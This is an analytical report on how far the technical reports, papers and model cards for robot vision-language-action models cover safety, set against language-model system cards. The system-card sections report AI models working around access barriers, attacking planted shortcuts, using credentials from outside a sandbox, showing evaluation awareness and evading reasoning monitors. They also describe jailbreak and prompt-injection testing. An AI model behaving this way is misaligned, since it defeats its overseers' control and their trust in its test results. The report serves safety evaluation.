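# Safety content in the technical reports of robot foundation models

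## Robot foundation models and the documents their makers publish

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on data from many robots and tasks so that it can be used or adapted for many more. Most are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written or spoken instruction, such as "fold the towel", and output motor commands. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, released its first VLA, π0, in October 2024. The chipmaker NVIDIA followed in March 2025 with GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots. Figure and Tesla run their humanoids on their own models, and several Chinese developers also publish VLAs.

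These models are moving out of the laboratory. NVIDIA (2026) announced version N1.7 of GR00T in April as "factory-floor ready", and in October Physical Intelligence opened a beta service that lets customers run its latest models on their own robots. Unlike a chatbot's errors, a robot model's errors can directly break objects or injure people. Developers of language models publish a long safety document with each major release, but developers of robot models mostly publish papers, short model cards, blog posts and videos. It is far from clear how much someone who wants to use such a robot near people can learn about its safety from these materials.

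### How a VLA works

A VLA is built on a backbone, a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the internet. The backbone supplies general knowledge, such as what an air fryer looks like. Physical Intelligence's first model, described in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), uses PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It adds a network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, which produces the movements. The later π0.7 has the same design, with a backbone of 4 billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

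Developers then train the model on demonstrations. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while the system records the camera images, joint positions and commands. The model learns to produce the commands from the images and the instruction. Developers usually mix data from several robot bodies (embodiments) so that one model can drive a single arm, a pair of arms or a humanoid. Because teleoperation is slow, they have begun to supplement it with video of people at work. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) lists 23,500 hours of teleoperation and 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras for GR00T 2, which NVIDIA showed in November 2026.

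The part that produces movement comes in two main designs. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, divides each of seven dimensions of movement into 256 steps and generates the resulting codes one after another, much as a language model generates words; *CrossVLA* (2026) contrasts this with the flow matching of π0. In flow matching, training takes a demonstrated sequence of commands $A$ and blends it with random noise $\epsilon$:

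$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

A network $v_\theta$ sees the blend, the images, the instruction and the state of the robot, and learns to predict the direction $A - \epsilon$, which leads from the noise to the demonstrated commands. When the robot runs, there is no demonstration to blend in. The network starts from pure noise at $\tau = 0$ and follows its own predictions in small steps of size $\delta$,

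$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta,$$

until it reaches $\tau = 1$ and has a usable sequence of commands. π0 takes ten such steps. The 552-billion-parameter model in *ScaleVLA* (2026) takes four.

The model outputs an action chunk, a short run of commands computed together. π0's chunks hold 50 commands, about one second of movement at its top rate. On LIBERO, a set of simulated test tasks, ScaleVLA predicts 16 commands and carries out eight before it plans again. This affects safety because the commands already computed do not change if a hand enters the robot's path in the middle of a chunk. The robot carries on until the next plan unless something outside the model stops it, such as a force limit in the arm or a person at the emergency stop.

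Post-training for particular tasks comes last. Part of post-training a language model is teaching it which answers people prefer, including refusals. For π0, post-training meant further training on selected demonstrations to make the robot fluent at jobs such as folding laundry, using 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. The term therefore means different things in the two fields, and *CrossVLA* calls the counterpart of preference training still "nascent" for VLAs.

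GR00T 2 still turns images and an instruction into commands, but it also predicts a video of the next few seconds together with the movements that would produce what it shows. NVIDIA calls it a world-action model.

### Why a refusal in text need not become a refusal to move

Developers of chat models train them to decline harmful requests, but there are good reasons to doubt that a VLA inherits this behavior from its backbone.

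A robot model may have no way to express a refusal. *VLAFlow* (2026) compares several ways of training VLAs, and in all of them the deployed model outputs only movements. A chat model can decline in words, but a model with no text output can decline only through what the arm does, and its training has given it no particular reason to hold the arm back. Freezing the backbone does not solve this. ScaleVLA's training updates only the action head, so the backbone keeps whatever it has learned about poisons or sockets. But the action head learns from demonstrations, and Chen, Gao and colleagues point out in *HazardArena* (2026) that standard datasets consist mainly of successfully completed tasks. Hardly any of this data shows a robot receiving an instruction and not carrying it out.

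Chen and colleagues built pairs of simulated scenes that call for the same movement but have different consequences. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on a tray in the first scene and on a cooktop in the second. They then trained four VLAs on the safe scenes only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones, although they had never seen an unsafe instruction in training.

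General language models show a similar loss when they steer a robot, even though they can still write. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven of these models five hazardous requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when asked for instructions in text, but only 18 to 25% of the time when controlling a simulated robot, depending on how they issued commands. Six of them also controlled a real robot by commanding the position of its gripper, and refused 18% of 612 trials. One of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused none of its real-robot trials, although it had refused every text request.

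Part of the drop comes from errors in perception. Most often in the transcripts, the model misidentified the object and missed the hazard. But these errors cannot explain the whole drop, because it also appeared when Sun and colleagues gave the models a list of the objects on the table. When asked for a plan in text, the models refused to put a screwdriver into a toaster in 53 of 70 samples. With the same list and control of the simulated gripper, they never refused that task. The study is small, with one wording per task, and a language model labelled the simulated runs. It also did not test VLAs. But if models that can answer "no" refuse less often when they control a gripper, it seems optimistic to rely on refusal in VLAs, which cannot.

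A physical refusal is harder to define than a written one. Standing still is fine for an arm at rest but may be a bad idea for an arm holding a full kettle over somebody's lap. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) argues that a model has to suppress the prohibited behaviour at any stage of a task and produce an alternative suited to the robot's current state. Chen and colleagues generate training examples in which the robot approaches the scene and then returns to a safe resting position.

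A report that gives only the share of harmful tasks completed will make a weak model look safer than it is, because clumsy failures lower that share just as refusals do. A robot that drops the power bank on the way to the cooktop causes no fire, but it has not refused the task. To distinguish the two, Chen and colleagues record separately whether the robot engages with the task, whether it reaches a nearly irreversible point, and whether it finishes.

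### Physical and semantic safety

The hazards in these experiments come from what an action means, which robotics has only recently had to consider. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, note that robotics safety research was, until recently, mostly about avoiding collisions and reducing hazards close to the robot. This older concern is physical safety, which means avoiding collisions, excessive force, falls and dropped loads. An arm that swings into a person's elbow while reaching for a cup is a failure of physical safety, whatever the instruction was.

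Semantic safety concerns actions that are harmful because of their context. A robot that serves peanuts to a person with a nut allergy can harm them even if it moves slowly, grips gently and touches nobody, and a force sensor would register nothing unusual. To prevent this, the system has to recognize peanuts as an allergen, have information about the person's allergy, and use both to control its movements.

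Physical and semantic safety call for different evidence. Engineers can test physical safety with force measurements, speed limits and protective stops, and the discipline of ensuring that these protective functions work when needed is called functional safety. Semantic hazards are open-ended. Chen and colleagues sort theirs into seven categories (food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity), and some of these hazards, such as those to privacy, involve no dangerous motion. A developer who reports that its robot stops on contact has therefore addressed only physical safety, while correct answers to questions about bleach don't show that a model can move a robot's arm without hitting things.

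### Four kinds of document

A research paper, written for other researchers, usually explains a model's architecture, training data and training method, and compares its performance with that of rivals. Black and colleagues organised their experiments around four questions: how well π0 performs after its first round of training, how well it follows commands, how it compares with specialised methods for dexterous work, and whether it can learn long tasks with many stages. All four are about capability, which is normal for a research paper. A technical report is the developer's own long write-up of a model, and it usually has the same form, whether or not it is peer reviewed.

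A model card is shorter and more standardised. Its readers may download the model and build on it. The card for NVIDIA's *GR00T N1 2B* (2025) has fields for the licence, the intended users, the release date and the geography of deployment ("Global"). The licence field makes the user responsible for complying with applicable laws. Cards commonly also list limits and evaluations. A card's author often cannot know which robot the model will end up in. For example, NVIDIA offers N1.7 for developers to post-train for "their specific humanoid robot or task".

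Company posts and demonstrations address customers, investors, journalists and possible recruits. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) is a fairly informative example. It includes videos and charts of success rate and throughput (work done per unit of time), and ends with an invitation to join or collaborate with the company. It also reports that the robot, when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer without further help, made a few false starts and did not finish. A demonstration on its own, whether a video or a live event, typically shows a run the company picked, with no count of the runs it left out.

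The fourth kind is the system card, which developers of language models publish for customers, researchers and officials who want to judge a release. It usually reports tests of refusal and misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI issued one for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic issued one for Claude Opus 5.5. This report uses system cards as a standard of comparison, but the comparison is only partly fair because developers of chat models also run the finished product, which developers of robot models often do not.

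One release can come with several documents. Physical Intelligence published its post on π0.7 and submitted the paper, *π0.7* (2026), on the same day, so a topic missing from one may appear in the other.

Two series of models, Physical Intelligence's π and NVIDIA's GR00T, have version numbers and releases that can be dated. Physical Intelligence keeps a dated list on its website. The Tech Portal's *NVIDIA launches 'Groot N1', an open-source AI foundation model for humanoid robotics* (2025) covered the launch of N1, and The Decoder's *Captive to industry, robots now dream of work* reported N1.5 from the Computex trade fair. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) is itself dated. Figure and Tesla present their progress mainly through posts and demonstrations, which are harder to sort into versions.

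| Date | Developer | Release | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | Physical Intelligence | π0 | First general model, across several robot bodies |
| 4 February 2025 | Physical Intelligence | π0, weights and code | Anyone can download and adapt it |
| March 2025 | NVIDIA | GR00T N1 | Open model for humanoid robots |
| 22 April 2025 | Physical Intelligence | π0.5 | Cleaning kitchens and bedrooms new to the robot |
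| May 2025 | NVIDIA | GR00T N1.5 | Better handling of unfamiliar surroundings |
| 17 November 2025 | Physical Intelligence | π*0.6 | Learning from the robot's own experience |
| 15 December 2025 | NVIDIA | GR00T N1.6 | New backbone; tests on more real robots |
| 16 April 2026 | Physical Intelligence | π0.7 | Early signs of recombining skills for new tasks |
| 17 April 2026 | NVIDIA | GR00T N1.7 (early access) | Commercial licence |
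| 13 October 2026 | Physical Intelligence | Beta of its API | Customers fine-tune and run models on their own robots |
| November 2026 | NVIDIA | GR00T 2 | Learning from video of people; NVIDIA promised the weights for December 2026 |

### Eight items and a word search

Comparing a paper with a blog post is only fair if both face the same questions. The comparison uses eight items for every document:

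1. hazards and limits of use that the developer states;
2. training or design meant to avoid harm;
3. refusal of harmful instructions;
4. success or failure rates, with the number of trials;
5. the kinds of failure and their severity, including interventions, where a person stops, corrects or takes over from the robot;
6. testing near people or under misuse;
7. testing by outsiders;
8. safety conditions for release or deployment.

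Safety material can appear anywhere in a document, including appendices and captions, so a full-text search supplements the reading. The search words are *safe*, *harm*, *refuse*, *hazard*, *collision*, *injury*, *force*, *emergency stop* and *intervention*, and related words such as *unsafe*. For Chinese documents, the equivalents are 安全 (safe), 伤害 (harm or injury), 拒绝 (refuse), 危险 (hazard), 碰撞 (collision), 力 (force), 急停 (emergency stop) and 干预 (intervention). Hits need checking by eye because "force" also appears in "reinforcement learning", and 安全 means both safety and security.

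The written text of the π0.7 post contains none of the English safety terms, but Physical Intelligence may still have considered safety and taken precautions it did not report. A laboratory can keep a person beside the stop button through every trial without mentioning it. The company that sells the arm may have set the arm's force limits and described them in its manual. A developer may also run tests that it shares only with customers.

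If nobody describes a safety test, buyers cannot weigh it and outside researchers cannot repeat it. It is just as easy to overestimate how much safety testing was done, since a paper can use the word "safe" a dozen times in its introduction and contain no safety test.

### How to read a success rate

The most common safety-relevant number in these documents is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed the task, though developers publish it for another purpose. Trial counts are often small. Black and colleagues, for example, averaged their scores for π0 over ten trials per task. Even if a robot succeeds in all ten trials, its long-run failure rate remains uncertain.

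Suppose that it fails each trial with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than this, $n$ trials would all succeed less than one time in twenty.

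| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A robot that fails a quarter of the time can still succeed in ten out of ten trials. Showing that its failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 trials without a failure. At two minutes a trial, that is about 100 hours for one task on one robot.

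According to Infobae, a humanoid running the smaller version of GR00T 2 served popcorn successfully in all 48 trials, but its failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The Russian-language report *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) states that GR00T 2, with a reasoning model to plan the steps, assembled a toy aeroplane in 98 of 100 attempts. Extending the calculation to allow for two failures gives an upper bound of roughly 6.2%, nearly the same as for the perfect score.

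The bound also holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Ten runs on one table under one light are weak evidence of how a robot will perform in a different kitchen. The choice of tasks also affects the result. GR00T 2 averaged 95% on 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each, but Infobae, citing TechRepublic, adds that NVIDIA had picked those tasks from among the ones that already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. The average therefore covers tasks that suit the model, and the success rate on a new task may be lower.

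Some scores measure task progress rather than success rate. Black and colleagues gave a run 1.0 for full success and a fraction for partial success. When π0 cleared a table, the score was the share of objects that ended up in the right bin. An average of 0.9 could come from nine perfect runs and one total failure, or from ten runs in which the robot misplaced one object in ten. This difference matters to a person standing nearby. Interventions make scores even harder to interpret unless the developer states whether a run still counts as a success after someone has stepped in.

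Small failure rates also add up in daily use. A robot with a 90% success rate that does 50 tasks a day will fail about five times a day. This may be acceptable for folding towels, which somebody can refold, but it would be intolerable for handling pans of hot oil. The success rate doesn't measure how serious a failure is, so a crooked fold and a burn each count as one failure.

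## What language-model system cards report about safety

Developers of language models have mostly moved away from single scores like the success rate. Their system cards separate kinds of failure, and some grade them by severity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, are good examples of the format. Both companies have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November. These newer documents cover much of the same material and show some of the format's weaknesses more clearly.

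### Hazards and conditions for release

Language-model developers usually name a dangerous capability in advance and attach safeguards to it, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. Astra is the company's first model at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore encrypted its stored copies of the model and made alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within what people have authorised, a condition of internal use. It also automatically monitors all tool use in Astra's external deployment.

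Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it can give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon, and CB-2 when it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had reached only CB-1 and released it with expanded biological safeguards. Anthropic offers its strongest model as Fable, which has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and which vetted organisations can apply to use.

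Applying these thresholds requires more judgement than their names suggest. Anthropic had teams attempt research tasks using Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes these results and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher score would have met the threshold.

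### Refusal, over-refusal and attacks

OpenAI trains its models on worked examples of how to apply the Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour. It measures a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break OpenAI's safety policies. The test conversations resemble real ones that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that Astra matches or outperforms its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on these tests and is less likely to refuse harmless requests.

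Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5 did, mainly when the requests concerned illegal substances. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent that writes code and operates a computer, without the safeguards it applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. Neither result means much alone, because a model can improve one or the other by refusing more or fewer requests of every kind.

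The same trade-off affects the classifiers, separate programs that screen requests before the main model answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop alone doesn't establish this, because fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks.

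Developers test for misuse by attacking their own models. One form of attack is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusal training. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from automated attackers instructed to defeat GPT models. OpenAI expected earlier models to do badly on this set, so part of Astra's lead comes from how OpenAI built the test. OpenAI partly allowed for this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

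A prompt injection is a malicious instruction in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train and test against these attacks. On those internal tests, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, ran 1,810 of its own against a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. Within 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

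The internal failure rate of 0.21% and Gray Swan's 8.5% look wildly different, but only because Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts. If every attempt succeeded with the same probability $q$, independently of the others, then

$$1-(1-q)^{15} = 0.085 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6% per attempt. If the successes clustered in a few weak scenarios, the average for a single attempt would be higher. So the outside attacks worked perhaps three times as often as the internal ones, or more. The two sets of attacks differ, which makes the ratio rough, but a model will often do better against the attacker that helped to train it.

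### Actions taken with tools

The tests closest to robotics are those in which the model takes actions. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed without causing harm. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must pause and ask the user for approval.

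| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those tracked | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, and it did not reduce Astra's disclosures of data. A single success rate would not have shown these differences.

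Other tests check what a model does when something blocks its way. After a warning such as "access denied", Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. After OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company's systems in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also planted shortcuts in the computer systems around some very hard hacking exercises. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcuts in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases.

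Anthropic ran a similar test on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that the model should not leave. Most of the scenarios could not be solved inside the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Robot developers rarely test this many scenarios, because trials on a real arm are slow.

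OpenAI also grades misbehaviour by severity. It replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, which received about 53% fewer flags at severity level 3 or above than Sol. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and detected the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In robotics, the nearest equivalent would be a log of interventions that records why somebody stopped the robot and what would probably have happened otherwise.

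### Outside testers and the limits of the tests

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, and much of OpenAI's evidence for Astra also comes from its own tests. Both companies also use outside testers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR, an organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, and a second evaluator, Frontier Design. OpenAI's card has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. One of Anthropic's outside partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic reported the incident in the card and rated its severity as low.

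A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Text suggesting that the model was under evaluation appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. OpenAI's newest card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

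Reading the model's written reasoning is one way to check for this, but OpenAI found that Astra controls that text better than Sol does and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. This is a reason for some caution about Astra's clean results. OpenAI also warns that the zero rate on the planted shortcuts doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of such limitations, and it later corrected some health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. A dated change log records these revisions.

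### The same format applied to a robot model

*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, July 2026) is a model card for a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. Google DeepMind also makes the Gemini language models. The card's headings cover known limitations, mitigations and safety evaluations. It is a few pages long, with five sentences on safety.

| Item | Content of the card |
|---|---|
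| Hazards and limits | Weak on tasks unlike its training and on robots with many joints; mobile platforms and whole-body control are out of scope |
| Training or design against harm | "Safety filtering" of the training data; no text output |
| Refusal of harmful instructions | None reported |
| Success rates | Graphs for two robots, without trial counts |
| Kinds and severity of failure | Mention of collision rates and motion quality, without results |
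| Tests near people or under misuse | Mention of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to cause failures), without methods or results; nothing on people |
| Outside testing | No outside safety assessment |
| Conditions for release | Access for selected "trusted testers" only; recommended safeguards for the rest of the robot system |

The numbers in the card measure learning. Google DeepMind tested how the success rate rose with the average hours per task on two robots that were not part of the model's training until post-training. On the SO101, version 2 rose from 6.7% to 53.3%, while version 1 reached only 6.7%. On a Dexmate robot, version 2 rose from 24.4% to 75.6% and version 1 from 13.3% to 33.3%. Version 2 is a large improvement in capability, but it still failed about a quarter of the time on the Dexmate robot, where it did best.

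The trial counts are missing, but the smallest number that could produce all four Dexmate percentages is 45, and for the SO101 it is 15. With those counts, the 95% interval would run from about 61% to 86% around the 75.6% figure, and from about 30% to 75% around the 53.3% figure. The true counts may be larger, but readers shouldn't have to infer them from percentages.

Google DeepMind reports that it ran safety evaluations for specific robot bodies, "tracking metrics such as collision rates, motion quality, and out-of-distribution robustness" (how well the model performs in situations unlike its training). These metrics are sensible, but Google DeepMind doesn't identify the robots it tested, give any collision rates, or define a collision, which could include both brushing a cardboard box and striking a person's hand.

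This gap will matter more as such models enter factories. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, a newer model, succeeded 96% of the time when sorting parts on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz. That figure does not show whether the failures were parts put in the wrong bin or parts thrown across the line.

Google DeepMind also argues that a model that outputs only movements "inherently minimizes standard generative content risks". This is true, since a model without text output cannot write instructions for making a poison, but it also cannot refuse a request in writing. To deal with this, the card recommends layers around the VLA: a separate reasoning model for semantic safety; low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force; and functional safety mechanisms in the hardware. The advice is sound, but it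 leaves most of the safety work to whoever assembles the robot, and the card contains no test of the layers working together.

### What carries over to robots

Refusal testing also works for robots if the tester watches what the robot does. A tester could use paired scenes like those of Chen and colleagues to report both refusals and over-refusals. Over-refusals matter because a kitchen robot that never touches a knife would be of little use. If a separate model screens the instructions, the test should cover the screening model and the VLA together. OpenAI's practice of giving every task a safe route to completion is also worth copying, because it shows whether a robot caused harm unnecessarily, for example by pushing a glass off the table when it could have reached around it.

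Misuse tests can also be adapted to robots. For example, a jailbreak test could split a harmful instruction into innocent-looking steps, and a prompt injection test could put a note on a refrigerator door in view of the robot's camera. Counting attacks that succeed within 15 attempts suits robots particularly well, since a child who makes an inappropriate request will probably repeat it.

Outside testing is just as valuable in robotics but harder to arrange. An outside evaluator can test a chat model over the internet, but testing a VLA requires a robot, preferably the same one the developer used. Published weights help because anyone with the hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. Evaluation awareness is probably a smaller worry for VLAs that produce no written reasoning, but these models can still behave differently in use than in tests because a kitchen doesn't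 look much like a tidy laboratory table.

The thresholds for weapons knowledge apply poorly to robots. A model that outputs only joint movements cannot explain how to make a pathogen, so readers would learn almost nothing from a robot card that reported passing CB-2. Tying safeguards to other capabilities could still be useful. For example, a developer might require stronger safeguards once a robot can work unattended in a home or lift enough weight to crush a hand.

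Some of what a robot needs has no counterpart in a system card. Safe stopping is the clearest case. A robot arm moving at speed $v$ keeps going for a reaction time $t$ and then brakes with deceleration $a$, so it travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If it first finishes half a second of commands that the model has already computed, it travels 60 centimetres before it stops. If a separate protective stop reacts within 0.02 seconds, it travels 12 centimetres. With the same model, only the arm with the protective stop is likely to stop before reaching a person half a metre away.

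Contact force also depends on the robot's body. When a part of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ comes to rest over a distance $s$, the average force is $mv^2/(2s)$. For a 5-kilogram part moving at 1 metre per second, this is 250 newtons if it stops over 1 centimetre, and 50 newtons if padding increases that distance to 5 centimetres. A safety report would therefore have to state the load, the speed and the contact surface.

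A chat model that stops responding does nothing further, but a standing humanoid that loses motor power may fall on someone beside it, so its emergency stop also needs testing. A developer would need to report how often the robot fell, in which direction, and whether it was carrying anything. Dangerous versions of tests with people in the workspace would have to use dummies or force sensors instead of volunteers. Google DeepMind's card lists force and balance as matters for other parts of the system, and states that its evaluations centred on two-armed robots working from a standing position.

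### Whether the yardstick is fair to small models

A small team that builds research models could reasonably object to this comparison, because holding it to the standard of a company whose product is used worldwide would mostly penalize it for its size. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and the company engages outside evaluators under a framework it wrote partly to comply with rules in California and the European Union. A university group that shares a VLA with other laboratories has no customers to monitor and may own only one robot, and its model might fail half its tasks even under good conditions.

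Much of this is right, and it is a good reason not to compare documents by length or expect a research paper to include monitoring and release thresholds. But several of the eight items take almost no effort to report. A laboratory already knows how many trials it ran, and could easily note how often someone had to grab the robot arm and add a sentence on where nobody should use the model. Refusal tests take more work, but not an enormous amount. Sun and colleagues needed only five hazardous requests to show a large gap between text and action, and Chen and colleagues did their comparison in simulation.

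How much safety reporting to expect should depend on how the developer invites people to use the model. If the model stays on a laboratory bench with a trained operator beside it, a short statement of limits and an honest count of failures may be enough. Once the developer offers a commercial licence or lets customers run the model on their own robots, leaving out collisions and interventions is hard to justify. In any case, a lack of resources doesn't excuse Google DeepMind's omission, because it had already tracked the collision rates and could have reported them in one more line.

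## Research papers: Physical Intelligence's π0 to π0.7

Google DeepMind's card has headings for limitations and safety evaluations, though with little under them, whereas a research paper usually has no heading for safety. Physical Intelligence has described its models in a series of long papers, each building on the one before, from π0 in October 2024 to π0.7 in April 2026. The robots became much more capable over that time, but the papers' safety content hardly changed.

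| Item | π0, paper and launch post | π0.7, paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and limits | No hazards; some tasks unreliable | No hazards; lower success on unfamiliar tasks |
| Training or design against harm | Varied data that helps the robot recover from mistakes | Labels that steer the robot away from task mistakes |
| Refusal of harmful instructions | None | None; two tests reward following unusual instructions |
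| Success rates | Average scores over ten trials per task | Success rates and partial scores, without the number of robot trials |
| Kinds and severity of failure | Partial scores; videos of failed runs | Partial scores, with a few points for careful handling |
| Tests near people or under misuse | A remark that the robot recovers when someone interferes | None |
| Outside testing | None | None |
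| Conditions for release | None | None |

The word "safely" appears once in *π0.7*, about putting down a knife, and "harm" appears once, about low-quality data that makes a model perform worse. Outside groups have tested π0 models, but Physical Intelligence's papers include only the company's own tests.

### What "align" means for π0

In the π0 paper, Black and colleagues use "align" to mean post-training a language model "to enable it to follow instructions and perform user commands", and they suggest that post-training might play a similar part for robots. They want post-training to make π0 dexterous, efficient and robust. They do not list declining commands among the behaviours they want, although developers of chat models usually count refusing harmful requests as part of alignment.

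Following the user's instructions is a reasonable goal for a first model, since a robot that puts a kettle down where its owner asks is safer than one that ignores the request. But a robot that is aligned in this sense does whatever the user says.

π0 comes closest to addressing error avoidance in its mix of training data. A model that learns only from clean demonstrations rarely encounters mistakes, so it doesn't learn to recover from them. Black and colleagues therefore trained π0 first on a large, varied collection that includes clumsy runs and corrections, and then on selected fluent runs. This probably helps with physical safety, since a robot that can recover a slipping plate will break fewer plates, but they measured the benefit in task scores and did not count breakages.

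Those scores can be converted into object counts. In the launch post, Black and colleagues give π0 an average of 0.971 on the easier table-clearing task. Over ten runs with seven objects each, that means the robot put 68 of 70 objects in the right bin. On the harder version, with 12 objects per run, the score of 0.875 means 105 of 120. The score doesn't show what happened to the other 15, because the robot loses one point whether it puts a cup in the wrong bin, smashes it on the floor or never reaches it. In the egg-packing task, the robot earns a point for each egg in its slot, so it loses no more for crushing an egg than for leaving it in the bowl.

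The launch post includes videos of failed runs as well as successful ones, which is more than many companies show. It also mentions that the laundry-folding robot recovered when someone tried to interfere in various ways. This is the closest either document comes to a test near people, but it shows only that the robot resumes folding. Someone assessing safety would want to know what the arms did while the person's hands were among the clothes.

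In the limitations section of the paper, Black and colleagues write that "not all tasks in our evaluation work reliably" and that they cannot predict how much data near-perfect performance would need. The other limitations concern the choice of training data and whether the approach would extend to driving or walking robots. None of them concerns safety. In the launch post, Physical Intelligence lists safety as a frontier of research, along with long-horizon planning, self-improvement and robustness, and forecasts major advances on all four within a year. The advance in self-improvement came almost on schedule, with π\*0.6. But π0.7 came out about six months after that year ended and has no safety experiment.

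### π0.5 and a place to put a refusal

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) used a robot in homes where it had never been trained. The robot, which has two arms on a wheeled base, cleans a kitchen or bedroom in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots in real homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other robots and the web.

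π0.5 is also a partial exception to the rule that a VLA has no words with which to refuse. It works in two steps. Given the camera images and the robot's joint positions $o$ and an overall task $\ell$, such as "clean the kitchen", the model first writes a short subtask $\hat\ell$, such as "pick up the plate". It then produces a chunk of movements $a$ for that subtask:

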